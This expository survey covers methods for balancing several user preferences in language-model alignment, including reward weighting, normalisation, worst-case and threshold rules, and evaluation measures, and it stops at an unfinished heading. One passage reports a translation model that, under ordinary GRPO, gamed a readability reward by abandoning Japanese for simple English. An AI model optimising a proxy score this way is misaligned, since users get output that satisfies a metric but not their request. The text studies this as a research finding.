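# Methods for satisfying several user preferences at once in language model alignment

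## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

Language model alignment means making a language model respond the way people want. Much of this work treats what people want as a single quantity, so that one response is simply better or worse than another. But many ordinary requests involve several preferences at once. For example, a physics teacher might ask a model why the sky is blue and want an explanation that a physicist would accept and a beginner can read. A response can do very well on one of these preferences and badly on the other.

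The same question arises in *ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025), a collection of some 13,400 "why" questions. A high-school student may be content to hear that sunlight scatters off air molecules, while a physics graduate may want the law that scattering varies with the inverse fourth power of the wavelength. *Explainable AI in Usable Privacy and Security* (2025) describes a similar conflict in explanations of privacy and security, where wording precise enough for experts suits lay readers less well because they generally prefer less technical language.

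This example uses three possible answers to the teacher, each with invented scores out of 10 for expertise (whether a specialist would accept it) and accessibility (whether a beginner can read it).

| Answer | Expertise | Accessibility | Average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the scattering law, with its derivation | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| B: a middling text with some of each | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
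| C: everyday words, no law | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

A and C have the higher average quality, which is the mean score over all preferences. B has the better balance, which is how well the worst-served preference scores relative to the others. Which matters more depends on the teacher. Losing half a point of average quality may be worthwhile if the text then works for both readers.

Sometimes an answer exists that scores 9 on both, which removes the difficulty. How often two preferences conflict can be measured. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) took pairs of responses that human annotators had scored on several qualities, and counted how often the response that scored higher on one quality scored lower on another. This happened in 3% of pairs for helpfulness and correctness, 20% for helpfulness and complexity, and 77% for helpfulness and concision, so the annotators usually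 found the wordier response more helpful. However, the count does not reliably predict the results of training. On a second dataset, scored by GPT-4, helpfulness and truthfulness conflicted in only 19% of pairs, yet every model that Tsoi and Dönmez trained for both ended with a lower truthfulness score than it started with. Long, repetitive outputs seem to account for much of that drop.

An obvious approach is to state the preference in the prompt. Joshi and colleagues asked GPT-4 for explanations at elementary-school, high-school and graduate level, then had people judge which level each one suited. The judgements matched the intended level about half the time, compared with 79% for explanations the researchers had gathered by hand from the web (a much smaller set, covering 40 questions rather than 400). *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (Panigrahi and August, 2026) tested newer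 models by asking for five versions of one scientific answer, for readers from college student to senior researcher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on vocabulary, but its share of unfamiliar words rose at every step for only 46% of the queries. DeepSeek-V3.1 made each version longer than the last for 99% of them. So the models lengthened their answers for experts much more reliably than they made them more technical. Both tests asked for text for one reader at a time, and the teacher's request for one text that serves both readers is presumably harder.

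### Whose preferences

The phrase "several preferences" covers three different situations.

One user may want several things from one answer, as the teacher does. *MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. Each request comes with a list of objectives in plain language, such as concise wording or an explanation for a beginner. An objective is a preference put in a form that can be scored. Each request also comes with preference weights, which are non-negative numbers that sum to one and set how much each objective counts. The main test uses 945 queries, each with four equally weighted preferences.

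Different users may want different trade-offs. The physicist asks for A, the beginner asks for C, and each gets a separate answer. The model then has to cover many settings. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) describe the goal as a model that users can steer to any preference weights when they use it. An early version of this idea, *Personalized Soups* (2023), simulated users who pick one side from each of three pairs of opposites. One pair offers a choice between a response that an elementary-school pupil can easily understand and one that only a PhD student in the field could. Users in that set-up can't ask for both, so it excludes users like the teacher, who does.

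Several people may also have to share one answer. A museum panel about the sky has one text for all visitors, and no single visitor sets the weights. Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that success with individuals does not carry over to populations, or vice versa. Overall figures can also hide errors within groups. In their worked example, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large second group favour an option. A model that swaps the two percentages still matches the overall 50% but is wrong by 60 points for each group.

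The arithmetic is much the same in all three situations. The numbers in the table could stay the same if its columns held the physicist's score and the beginner's score. The situations differ in who may set the weights and in whether the person left with a 3 has another answer available.

### How training puts a preference into a model

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and software draws one of them. The probability of a whole response is the product of the drawn tokens' probabilities. In this sense the model is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response, and preference training changes those probabilities.

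Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does so with the help of a reward model, a model that scores a finished response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual recipe. Developers start from a model that they have already fine-tuned on good example responses. Annotators compare pairs of its responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers fit the reward model to these marks. The common assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

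P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

If two responses get the same score from the reward model, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 50%. If the first scores one point higher, the probability is about 73%, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of those that score well.

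Without a brake, this last step would push all the probability onto whatever response happens to score highest, including odd responses unlike anything the annotators judged. Developers therefore charge the policy for drifting from the reference model, the model it started from. The charge is the KL penalty. It equals a constant β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(policy(y) / ref(y)) over the responses that the new policy writes. The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model would rarely write. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy among responses where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the output. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average of

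r(y) − β × log(policy(y) / ref(y))

This problem has an exact solution:

best(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

The new probability of each response is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by exp(reward / β) and divided by the total Z so that the probabilities sum to one.

To see why the formula holds, consider moving a small amount of probability from one response to another. The move gains the difference in reward, but it also adds a penalty that grows the further the second response already is above its reference probability. At the best policy, no such move improves the total, so r(y) − β × log(policy(y) / ref(y)) must be the same for every response. Otherwise, shifting probability towards a response with a higher value would still help. Rearranged, the log of the ratio equals the reward divided by β, plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives the formula. Rafailov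 and colleagues instead prove it by rewriting the training goal so that the policy affects only its own divergence from best(y). A divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions, so the optimum must be best(y).

Some numbers show how much β matters. Suppose the reference model writes A and C with probability 0.2 each and B with probability 0.6, and the reward is the average score from the table: 6 for A and C, 5.5 for B. With β = 1, B falls from 60% to 48%. With β = 0.1 it falls to 1%, and A and C share the rest. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, make the general point that errors which look minor in the reward can grow large at this stage. (Their β is the inverse of the one here, so a large β in their formulas means a weak penalty.)

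Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the best policy, as β × log(best(y) / ref(y)) + β × log Z. Z is a sum over every possible response, and even estimating it takes a great deal of computation, but it cancels because the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Developers can then minimise the resulting loss directly on the annotators' pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Doing so raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, while still limiting how far the model moves from the reference model.

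For several objectives, the simplest change is to replace r(y) with a weighted sum of scores, as Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) did in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* when they extended DPO. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so each objective then contributes its own factor, exp(weight × score / β), to the best policy. This makes it plausible to handle objectives separately and combine them afterwards. Luo and colleagues also write the formula for one token at a time, which suits steering a model while it writes. This form requires judging unfinished text, and one way to do that is with a value function, a model that predicts from an unfinished response the score the finished one will get.

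### The Pareto front

The Pareto front is the set of outcomes where improving any objective means making another worse. If A, B and C are the only options, all three lie on the front. Moving from B to A, for example, gains expertise but loses accessibility. An answer at (5, 3) would not be on the front, because A is equally accessible and more expert. The front rules out options like this one, but it doesn't help in choosing between A, B and C.

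A policy assigns probability to many responses, so researchers usually plot its average scores. A policy that writes A half the time and C half the time averages (6, 6), which is better than B on both scores, so B is no longer on the front in such a plot. But each response a user receives from that policy still has one score of 9 and one of 3.

### What pooled feedback hides

Ordinary RLHF does not record such trade-offs. It combines the judgments of annotators with different preferences into one dataset and fits a single reward to all of them. Suppose half the annotators are physicists who rank answer A over B over C, and half are beginners who rank them in the opposite order. Every pairwise comparison then splits 50–50, so the best-fitting reward gives all three answers the same score, just as it would if the annotators had no preference.

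If physicists make up 60% of the annotators, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 60 to 40. The best-fitting scores put A about 0.27 above B and B about 0.27 above C. Identical annotators who each made these choices 60% of the time would produce exactly the same scores, so the data do not reveal the two camps. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that writes the three answers equally often, the closed-form solution yields A 93% of the time. C, the favourite of 40% of the annotators, appears in fewer than one response in 200.

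Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward fitted to pooled comparisons, given enough data and a flexible enough model, ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks an option by how often it beats a randomly drawn alternative. According to Halpern and colleagues, the rule favours compromises that few people object to over answers that some people love and others hate. It is also sensitive to near-duplicates among the alternatives. If a fourth answer, a slightly worse copy of B, is added to the 50–50 case, B's count rises because everyone prefers B to the copy. B then wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C. Pooled feedback can therefore favour either the compromise or the majority's favourite, and which one it favours may depend on which answers the annotators happened to see.

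Comparisons also don't show how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well-off. These users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most comparisons therefore favour answers that leave the grants out, and the reward for mentioning them falls, even though the students who need the information lose far more than the others gain. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

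The problem also arises with two objectives, not just two groups of people. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted one reward model to a dataset in which annotators had judged half the pairs of responses on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. When they tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into harmful output, it scored the harmful response above the safe one in 25% of pairs. A reward model fitted only to the harmlessness half made that mistake in 4% of pairs, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. Separate scores for the two objectives would at least have shown this trade-off, provided someone had recorded which objective each annotator was judging.

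### The choices to be made

Keeping the objectives separate means that someone has to make the decisions that pooled training makes by default. They have to score expertise and accessibility, then choose a rule for trading one against the other, such as a weighted sum or the worst-case rule, which maximises the score of the worst-served objective. They also need to choose measures of success, because average quality and balance can give different rankings, as they do for A and B, and judging a whole front requires separate measures, such as hypervolume. They then need a method, which may mean training a model for the chosen weights, combining models that each specialise in one objective, or steering a model whose parameters stay fixed. Good results still need checking, because the scores are only proxies for how the physicist and the beginner would judge the text.

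## Scoring the preferences and choosing how to trade them off

Answers A, B and C came with scores. For a real request, developers have to build something that produces the scores, and someone has to supply the preference weights.

Developers usually score each objective with a separate reward model, trained as in ordinary RLHF except that annotators compare responses on one quality at a time. Some objectives need no annotators. For example, *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) trained translation models partly on an existing readability measure for Japanese. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to fine-tune a small set of extra parameters for each objective, and scored a text by how much more probable those parameters made it.

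Scores from different reward models share no common unit. Under the Bradley-Terry model, adding five points to every response's score changes no comparison, so a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. The gaps between scores reflect how reliably people agree rather than how much they care. Annotators who compare texts for brevity will nearly always agree on which is shorter, so a brevity reward model can produce wide gaps even if nobody minds a few extra words.

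### Where the weights come from

The most direct way to set the weights is to let the user choose them, for example 70% expertise and 30% accessibility, but few people think about a request in such numbers. *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants advice on a sensitive political topic and would first have to decide how to balance honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. The paper instead uses a small network to predict the weights from the prompt.

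The network learns to predict a weight for each objective from the prompt alone. To create its training targets, each preferred response in an existing dataset of comparisons is scored on every objective. Each score is divided by a constant and exponentiated, then divided by the sum of the exponentials so that the target weights sum to one. This assumes that annotators preferred those responses because they balanced the objectives well for that kind of request. A preferred answer to a technical question, for instance, probably scores well on accuracy.

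They tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on four objectives, with predicted weights in one run and fixed equal weights in another. In Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, a judge model compares each response with one from an older GPT-4 model. The model trained with predicted weights won 63.5% of these comparisons, and the one trained with equal weights won 44.2%. However, equal weights are a weak baseline here, because ordinary reinforcement learning with a single reward model reached 55.3%. Because Arena-Hard measures overall quality, these results don't show whether the worst-served objective improved.

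The targets also depend on the arbitrary zero point. If a preferred response scores 2 on helpfulness and 1 on honesty, and the constant is 1, the weights are 73% and 27%. Adding one point to every honesty score doesn't change how any two responses compare on honesty, but it makes the weights 50% each. The network's only input is the prompt, so a physicist and a beginner who both type "why is the sky blue?" get the same weights.

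Past choices can distinguish those two users. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) starts from 42 attributes, such as concise, formal and empathetic. For each pair of responses that a user has compared, it looks for the three attributes that most raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one when added to the prompt. When the user sends a new prompt, the method finds the most similar earlier prompt and adds its three attributes. On a dataset with about 20 comparisons per user, this identified the preferred response in 66–67% of unseen pairs across three models. Pasting the user's earlier choices into the prompt got 55–59%, and guessing would get 50%.

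The method searches for a similar prompt because one person's preferences can shift between topics. Weights that suit the teacher's lesson plans, for example, may not suit the same teacher's own reading. When Yu and colleagues instead gave each user a single set of attributes for every topic, the results were worse than with the search on all three models. One user in the data also preferred a numbered recipe in reply to a question about lasagne, but flowing prose in reply to a question about last-minute exam revision. This is weaker evidence, because the rejected lasagne answer contained no recipe and said only that it depends on taste.

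A weighted sum needs numbers, but the attributes come without them. In *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use past choices to narrow down the trade-offs that a user accepts, without settling on one set of weights. For each choice, they subtract the rejected response's scores from the preferred response's scores. If the teacher picks B over A, the differences are -3.5 for expertise and +2.5 for accessibility. A weighted sum agrees with that choice only if the weight on expertise is below about 0.42. If the teacher also picks B over C, the weight has to be above about 0.58, so no weight fits both choices. This contradiction may be noise, and Zhang and colleagues drop choices that clearly conflict with all the trade-offs learned so far. It may also mean that no weighted sum describes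 what the teacher wants.

### Why a weight is not yet an influence

Suppose someone rescores expertise out of 100 and leaves accessibility out of 10. With equal weights, A gets 46.5, B gets 30.25 and C gets 19.5. A and C tied before the change, but now A wins easily, although neither the answers nor the weights have changed.

A short derivation shows what happened. A weighted sum gives response y the total

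total(y) = w₁ × s₁(y) + w₂ × s₂(y) + … + w_K × s_K(y)

where K is the number of objectives. Each score can be written as

s_k(y) = mean_k + spread_k × z_k(y)

The mean and the spread (the standard deviation) describe objective k's scores across the candidate responses, and z_k(y) is the number of standard deviations by which y lies above or below the mean. Substituting this into the total gives

total(y) = constant + (w₁ × spread₁) × z₁(y) + … + (w_K × spread_K) × z_K(y)

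The constant is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect the ranking. The ranking depends only on each response's standing on each objective, multiplied by that objective's influence, which is its weight times its spread. Rescoring expertise out of 100 multiplied its spread by ten, so equal weights acted like weights of 10/11 on expertise and 1/11 on the other objective.

The remedy is to normalise each objective by subtracting its mean and dividing by its spread before adding the objectives together. Each objective's influence then equals its weight exactly. Both objectives in the original table have the same spread, so normalising changes nothing there.

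Karmakar and colleagues measured the effect of removing normalisation. Their system scores harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty separately, and the spreads of these scores were in a ratio of about 6.4 : 4.5 : 1. With equal weights and no normalisation, the formula implies that honesty has 8.9% of the influence instead of a third. They ran the system with and without normalisation on 60 prompts at seven settings of the weights, and a judge model rated the responses on quality, honesty and safety. Removing normalisation lowered the harmonic mean of the three ratings from 0.741 to 0.524; this kind of average drops sharply when one value is low. Honesty fell from 0.660 to 0.414 and quality from 0.792 to 0.596, while safety hardly changed.

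The order of the damage fits the derivation, because honesty had the smallest spread and harmlessness the largest. The size of the damage is harder to interpret because the researchers switched off normalisation everywhere at once, including at a later step that adds the combined score to a second rating on a much larger scale. There, the second rating became about 500 times as large as the scores, leaving the weights with effectively no influence, and this must account for some of the drop. Even with normalisation, the requested weights correlated only weakly with the responses' ratings (0.21, not statistically significant), so normalised scores don't guarantee that a model's output will follow the weights.

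Weight times spread also leaves out how the objectives relate to each other. Ichihara and colleagues derived the correlation between one objective's score and an unweighted total. It equals

(spread_i + the sum over other objectives j of correlation_ij × spread_j) / spread of the total

If two unrelated objectives have spreads of 5 and 1, their correlations with their total are 0.98 and 0.20. Normalising the objectives makes both correlations 0.71. But if two of three normalised objectives always agree and are unrelated to the third, each of the two has a correlation of 0.89 with the total and the third has 0.45, so what the pair measures is in effect counted twice. This matters in practice because some common objectives, such as helpfulness and correctness, rarely conflict. Opposed objectives have the reverse problem, because they largely cancel out. In the table for A, B and C, expertise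 and accessibility have a correlation of −0.98 with each other and only about 0.1 each with their sum, so they have equal influence but the total barely follows either of them.

### Normalising during training

The same problem affects reinforcement learning. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) draws several responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's spread. It then raises the probability of the responses that scored above the mean. With several objectives, developers commonly add up the rewards before normalising, so the objective whose rewards vary most has the most influence on training.

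Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability reward varied more. Under ordinary GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese, replying instead in simple English that earned a readability score of 0.99. Across the test set, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, but accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and a judge model preferred the trained model's output to the original model's translations only 36% of the time. When the researchers normalised each reward separately, both scores rose slightly, readability from 0.67 to 0.69 and accuracy from 0.65 to 0.66, and the judge preferred the trained model's translations 69% of the time.

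*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to normalise each reward separately: normalising the sum loses information. Suppose a model writes two responses, and each can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If the first earns nothing and the second earns one point, GRPO gives them signals of −0.71 and +0.71. It gives the same signals if the second earns both points, whereas normalising each reward before adding gives −1.41 and +1.41. In experiments, separate normalisation did better than normalising the sum on tool use, mathematics and coding. The largest gain on AIME, a mathematics competition, was 6.3%, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports a similar comparison on another small model. Accuracy stayed at its peak with separate normalisation, but peaked early and then drifted down when the researchers added the rewards first.

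Normalisation can amplify noise. If every response in a group is about equally honest, the small differences between their honesty scores are mostly noise, and dividing by their small spread makes that noise as large as a real signal. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves this for a single reward: the minimum error in GRPO's training signal grows as the spread shrinks, and halving the spread quadruples it, other things being equal. Normalising each objective separately presumably causes the same problem for each one. It also does not remove double counting. *CorrGRPO* (2026) uses the correlations between rewards to rescale the training signal, but its combination with GDPO multiplies the whole signal by a single factor, which changes the size of each training step but not the relative weight of the objectives.

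### What each rule does with A, B and C

Once the scores are comparable, a rule has to turn several numbers into a choice. The table applies six versions to the three answers.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 6 | 5.5 | 6 | A or C |
| Weighted sum, 80% expertise | 7.8 | 5.5 | 4.2 | A |
| Worst-case rule | 3 | 5.5 | 3 | B |
| Most expertise, with accessibility of at least 5 | excluded | 5.5 | 3 | B |
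| Sum of square roots | 4.73 | 4.69 | 4.73 | A or C |
| Sum of logarithms | 3.30 | 3.41 | 3.30 | B |

A **weighted sum** can never select B, even though B is on the Pareto front of the three answers. If w is the weight on expertise, A gets 3 + 6w and C gets 9 − 6w, so at least one of them always gets 6 or more, while B always gets 5.5. On a plot of the two scores, B lies below the straight line from A to C, and a weighted sum can only select answers on the outer boundary of the set. Karmakar and colleagues prove that normalisation changes which weights select each answer but not which answers can be selected.

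A weighted sum of the scores is reasonable when one person bears every gain and loss, because a large gain in expertise can then make up for a small loss in accessibility, with the weights setting the exchange rate. Shifting an objective's zero point doesn't change how the answers rank, since it adds the same amount to every answer's total.

The **worst-case rule** compares the answers by their lower scores and picks B. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposed it for groups of people, to get around an impossibility result for aligning one reward to people who disagree. The case for the rule is stronger when the scores come from different people than when they reflect one person's several preferences. If the museum puts up answer A, the beginner gets an answer that scores 3 for them and doesn't benefit from the physicist's 9.

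Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, give a more practical argument for the worst-case rule. Some objectives, such as safety, should never fall below a certain level, and the right weights are often unknown. Developers can search for good weights on test prompts, but real prompts may differ. They can also infer weights from a user's past behaviour or demographic group, but this information is not always available and can mislead. The worst-case rule requires neither this search nor information about the user. But it protects every objective equally, which is itself a judgement about their importance.

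**Thresholds.** A third option is to maximise one objective while requiring the others to reach a minimum. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) takes this idea from the psychology of decision-making, where "satisficing" means accepting an option that is good enough in most respects. In a test that maximised helpfulness while requiring a minimum level of harmlessness, its method beat an earlier multi-objective method by 22.3% on helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4, and still met the minimum.

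Thresholds suit preferences that have a natural cut-off, such as a length limit, but setting the number is difficult. If the teacher wants the most expertise with accessibility of at least 3, the choice is A. With a minimum above 3 and up to 5.5, the choice is B, and above 5.5 and up to 9, it is C. Raising the minimum slightly above 5.5 therefore lowers expertise from 5.5 to 3. Above 9, no answer qualifies.

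Liu, Dong and colleagues use a threshold for another reason. They found that a model may keep maximising an easy objective almost regardless of the weights, because progress on the hard one is so much slower. They therefore count the easy reward only when the response reaches a set score on the hard objective. For example, a response might earn points for brevity only if its answer is correct. Models trained this way did better on the prioritised objective than models trained with only a larger weight on it.

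A **concave transform** is a function, such as the square root or the logarithm, under which each additional point adds less than the one before. Applying it to every score before adding them up rewards balance without ignoring the higher scores. A stronger curve rewards balance more, so in this example the logarithm favours B while the square root is too mild to do so. Adding logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the scores, and the product is 30.25 (5.5 × 5.5) for B and 27 for A and C.

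Logarithms also remove the problem of units, because multiplying all expertise scores by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves their order unchanged. But they make the result depend on the zero point again. Adding 10 to every score changes the products to 247 for A and C and about 240 for B, so B loses. Reward models often give negative scores, which have no logarithm, so developers would have to choose a constant to add, and the result would depend on that choice.

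### The coin flip

A policy that flips a coin between A and C averages (6, 6). If the worst-case rule compares average scores, the coin flip beats B by 6 to 5.5. If it compares individual responses, B wins, because every response from the coin flip scores only 3 on one of the two preferences. The first version averages the scores before taking the lowest, which gives the coin flip 6, while the second takes each response's lowest score before averaging, which gives 3. The second figure can never exceed the first.

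Son and colleagues define their rule on averages. They describe it as a game in which the policy tries to raise a weighted sum and an opponent chooses the weights that make the sum as low as possible, with the usual KL penalty. Consider that game with β = 0.1 and the reference model from the earlier example, which writes B 60% of the time. A and C mirror each other, so the opponent does best with equal weights. The best policy is then the one worked out earlier for the average score, which writes B in about 1% of responses. So a developer could train for the worst-case rule and get a model that almost never writes the answer which that rule would choose. (Their decoding method ends each step by taking the candidate with the highest weighted sum, so it couldn't choose B from these three complete answers either.)

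To get B, the developer has to use the lowest score within each response as the reward. With the same reference model and β, B then makes up more than 99.9% of the output.

The same thing happens with a threshold on an average score. Suppose the average accessibility score must be at least 5. A policy that writes A two-thirds of the time and C one-third of the time meets that requirement and averages 7 for expertise, compared with 5.5 for B, but two-thirds of its responses score 3 for accessibility.

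The weighted sum's inability to select B is therefore not a problem for policies judged on averages, since a better mixture exists. It is a problem when someone has to rely on a single response, as the teacher and the museum's visitors do. Someone who asks the model many questions is an intermediate case, because the good and bad scores may even out over a month, but each explanation still scores badly on one preference. If the physicist and the beginner ask separately, there is no reason to randomise, because the model can give each of them the answer that scores 9.

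### Objections to the worst-case rule

The rule compares scores from different objectives directly, so its choice depends on both their units and their zero points. Adding 3 to every accessibility score changes A to (9, 6), B to (5.5, 8.5) and C to (3, 12), and the rule now picks A. Since a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, an accident of training could determine which option the rule picks.

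Normalising the scores helps. B wins again if each score is measured in standard deviations from the average of the three answers. But the rule then judges an answer by how it compares with the other candidates instead of by its actual quality. Suppose three answers score 9.9, 10 and 10 for safety. The first is 1.4 standard deviations below the average, so safety may count as its worst objective, although the answer is almost perfectly safe. Where possible, it is better to give the scores a shared meaning. Expertise could be the share of specialists who accept the text, and accessibility the share of beginners who can follow it. Both then run from 0% to 100%, although someone still has to decide that losing a tenth of the specialists is as bad as losing a tenth of the beginners.

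A second objection is that an objective on which every answer scores badly can decide the result. Suppose the teacher also wants humour, and all three answers score 1 for it. Each answer's lowest score is then 1, so the rule ties them regardless of their scores for expertise and accessibility. If A scores 1.1 for humour, it wins by a tenth of a point. Son and colleagues find the same tendency in their game, where the opponent puts most of the weight on one objective when the KL penalty is weak.

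Noise has a similar effect. Suppose an answer deserves 5.5 on each of ten objectives, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest measured score will be about 4.0 on average, while the average of the ten scores will typically be off by only about 0.3. The rule's choice therefore depends on whichever score has the largest downward error, and an objective with an unreliable scorer will be the lowest more often than it should be.

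One fix is to measure how far each answer's score falls below the best candidate's score on the same objective. On expertise, A loses nothing and C loses 6. On humour, no answer loses more than 0.1, because even the best candidate scores little higher than the others. The largest loss on any objective is 6 for A and C and 3.5 for B, so a rule that minimises the largest loss picks B, and humour no longer affects the choice. This handles objectives on which no candidate does well, but not objectives with noisy scores, and the losses depend on which candidates the model happened to produce.

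Another reply is to limit how far the opponent can move each weight from what the user asked for, whereas the full worst-case rule lets it put all the weight on one objective. This milder rule is the same as the weighted sum if the weights can't move, and the same as the full worst-case rule if they can move freely. Suppose the teacher asks for equal weights and the weight on expertise may vary between 0.4 and 0.6. At the worst weights in that range, A and C score 5.4 and B scores 5.5, so B wins. If the range is only 0.45 to 0.55, A and C score 5.7 and win. B starts to win when the weights can move more than about 0.083 from equal.

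This version also works for users who don't want balance. A physicist who asks for 80% expertise, with a range of 0.7 to 0.9, gets A with a worst-case score of 7.2. If the teacher gives humour a weight of 0.1, with a maximum of 0.2, a 0.1-point difference in humour changes the total by at most 0.02. Limiting the weights in this way also removes most of the influence of noisy objectives.

A smooth variant charges the opponent for moving the weights, again by KL divergence. If u_k is the user's weight on objective k and τ is the size of the charge, the value of an answer works out as

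−τ × log(u₁ × exp(−s₁ / τ) + … + u_K × exp(−s_K / τ))

A very large τ gives the weighted sum and a very small one gives the worst-case rule. With equal weights, B overtakes A and C once τ falls below about 8.8. This is also a concave transform, since the exponential makes low scores count for more, but unlike the logarithm it accepts negative scores. Adding the same amount to every objective also leaves the ranking unchanged. Someone still has to choose τ, as with the range of weights, and here a modest change in either would give the teacher a different text.

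B may not be good enough for either group, and none of these replies addresses that. If specialists and beginners each reject any text below 6, B serves neither, while A at least serves the specialists. Luo and colleagues use this kind of cut-off, counting a response as a success only if every preference scores at least 3. The worst-case rule relies on a compromise having some value, which depends on what readers can do with a text that is middling on both counts.

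## Deciding how balance and average quality will be measured

Developers should choose their measures before they compare methods, because which method comes out best can depend on the measure. Some measures score one response at a time, while others score the whole range of trade-offs that a model offers as the preference weights change.

### Measures for a single response

The table applies five measures to the three answers. The last measure compares each answer with a response from the reference model. Here that response is invented, with scores of 4 for expertise and 6 for accessibility.

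| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Lowest score | 3 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Pass on every preference (at least 5) | no | yes | no |
| Harmonic mean | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Worst-case win against the reference answer | no | yes | no |

Luo and colleagues report the average score, the lowest score and the share of responses that pass on every preference. Their pass mark, 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, corresponds to 5 on a scale from 0 to 10.

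A pass rate is easy to understand, but it only records whether every score meets the cut-off. With a cut-off of 3, a response that scores four 3s passes, while one that scores three 5s and a 2 fails. The pass rate also falls as the number of preferences grows. If a response has an independent 90% chance of passing on each preference, it has a 66% chance of passing on all of them when there are four and a 35% chance when there are ten. The lowest score tends to fall for the same reason, so neither measure can fairly compare tests with different numbers of preferences.

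A response can also pass on every preference without doing what the user asked. In one example from Luo and colleagues, the user asks for a sentence that uses the words bench, kid, line, ride and sit. Their method's response begins "The bench kid line ride sit" and then describes children riding bicycles. It passed, scoring 4, 5, 3 and 4 on the four preferences. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate how well responses met the original request, which is a useful addition to any set of preference scores. On Llama-3.1-8B, one earlier method raised the average preference score from 3.36 to 4.03 but lowered the rating for meeting the request from 4.08 to 3.58.

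The harmonic mean is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. For A, that is 2 / (1/9 + 1/3) = 4.5. Its penalty for a low score weakens as objectives are added. If A had nine scores of 9 and one of 3, its harmonic mean would be 7.5. Like the logarithm, the harmonic mean needs positive scores.

Son and colleagues use the worst-case win rate. For each prompt, the new response wins if its lowest reward across the objectives is higher than the lowest reward of the reference model's response. B therefore wins 5.5 to 4, while A and C each lose 3 to 4. The size of the win makes no difference. As with the worst-case rule, an objective that always has the lowest rewards decides the result.

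Ties don't count as wins, which matters when scores are whole numbers. Suppose the reference model writes B 60% of the time and A and C 20% of the time each. An exact copy would win only 24% of comparisons, because it wins only when it writes B and the reference model writes A or C. A win rate below 50% therefore doesn't always mean that a model has got worse.

### Averaging before or after taking the lowest score

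Averaging scores before finding the lowest one can hide an imbalance within each response, as the coin flip between A and C showed. Anyone designing a test that averages scores over many prompts also has to choose which step comes first.

| What the model writes | Average quality | Lowest of the average scores | Average of the lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Always B | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
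| A and C in turn | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The last two columns are equal when the same objective scores lowest in every response, as with "always A". A gap between them means that the lowest-scoring objective changes from one response to the next.

Published results use both procedures. Luo and colleagues find the lowest score within each response and then average these scores. Lee and colleagues first average the rewards over the prompts, then compute all their measures from those averages. Son and colleagues compare individual responses to calculate their win rate, but in one chart they use "worst case" to mean the objective with the lowest average reward.

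The order of averaging and taking the harmonic mean can noticeably change a reported result. When Karmakar and colleagues switched off normalisation, the harmonic mean in their prompt-by-prompt comparison was 0.524, but the harmonic mean of the three average ratings is about 0.59. The figures probably differ because the researchers took the harmonic mean within each response before averaging. With normalisation on, the gap is smaller (0.741 against about 0.79).

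For the teacher and the museum, the average of the lowest scores is the relevant figure.

### Measures for a set of trade-offs

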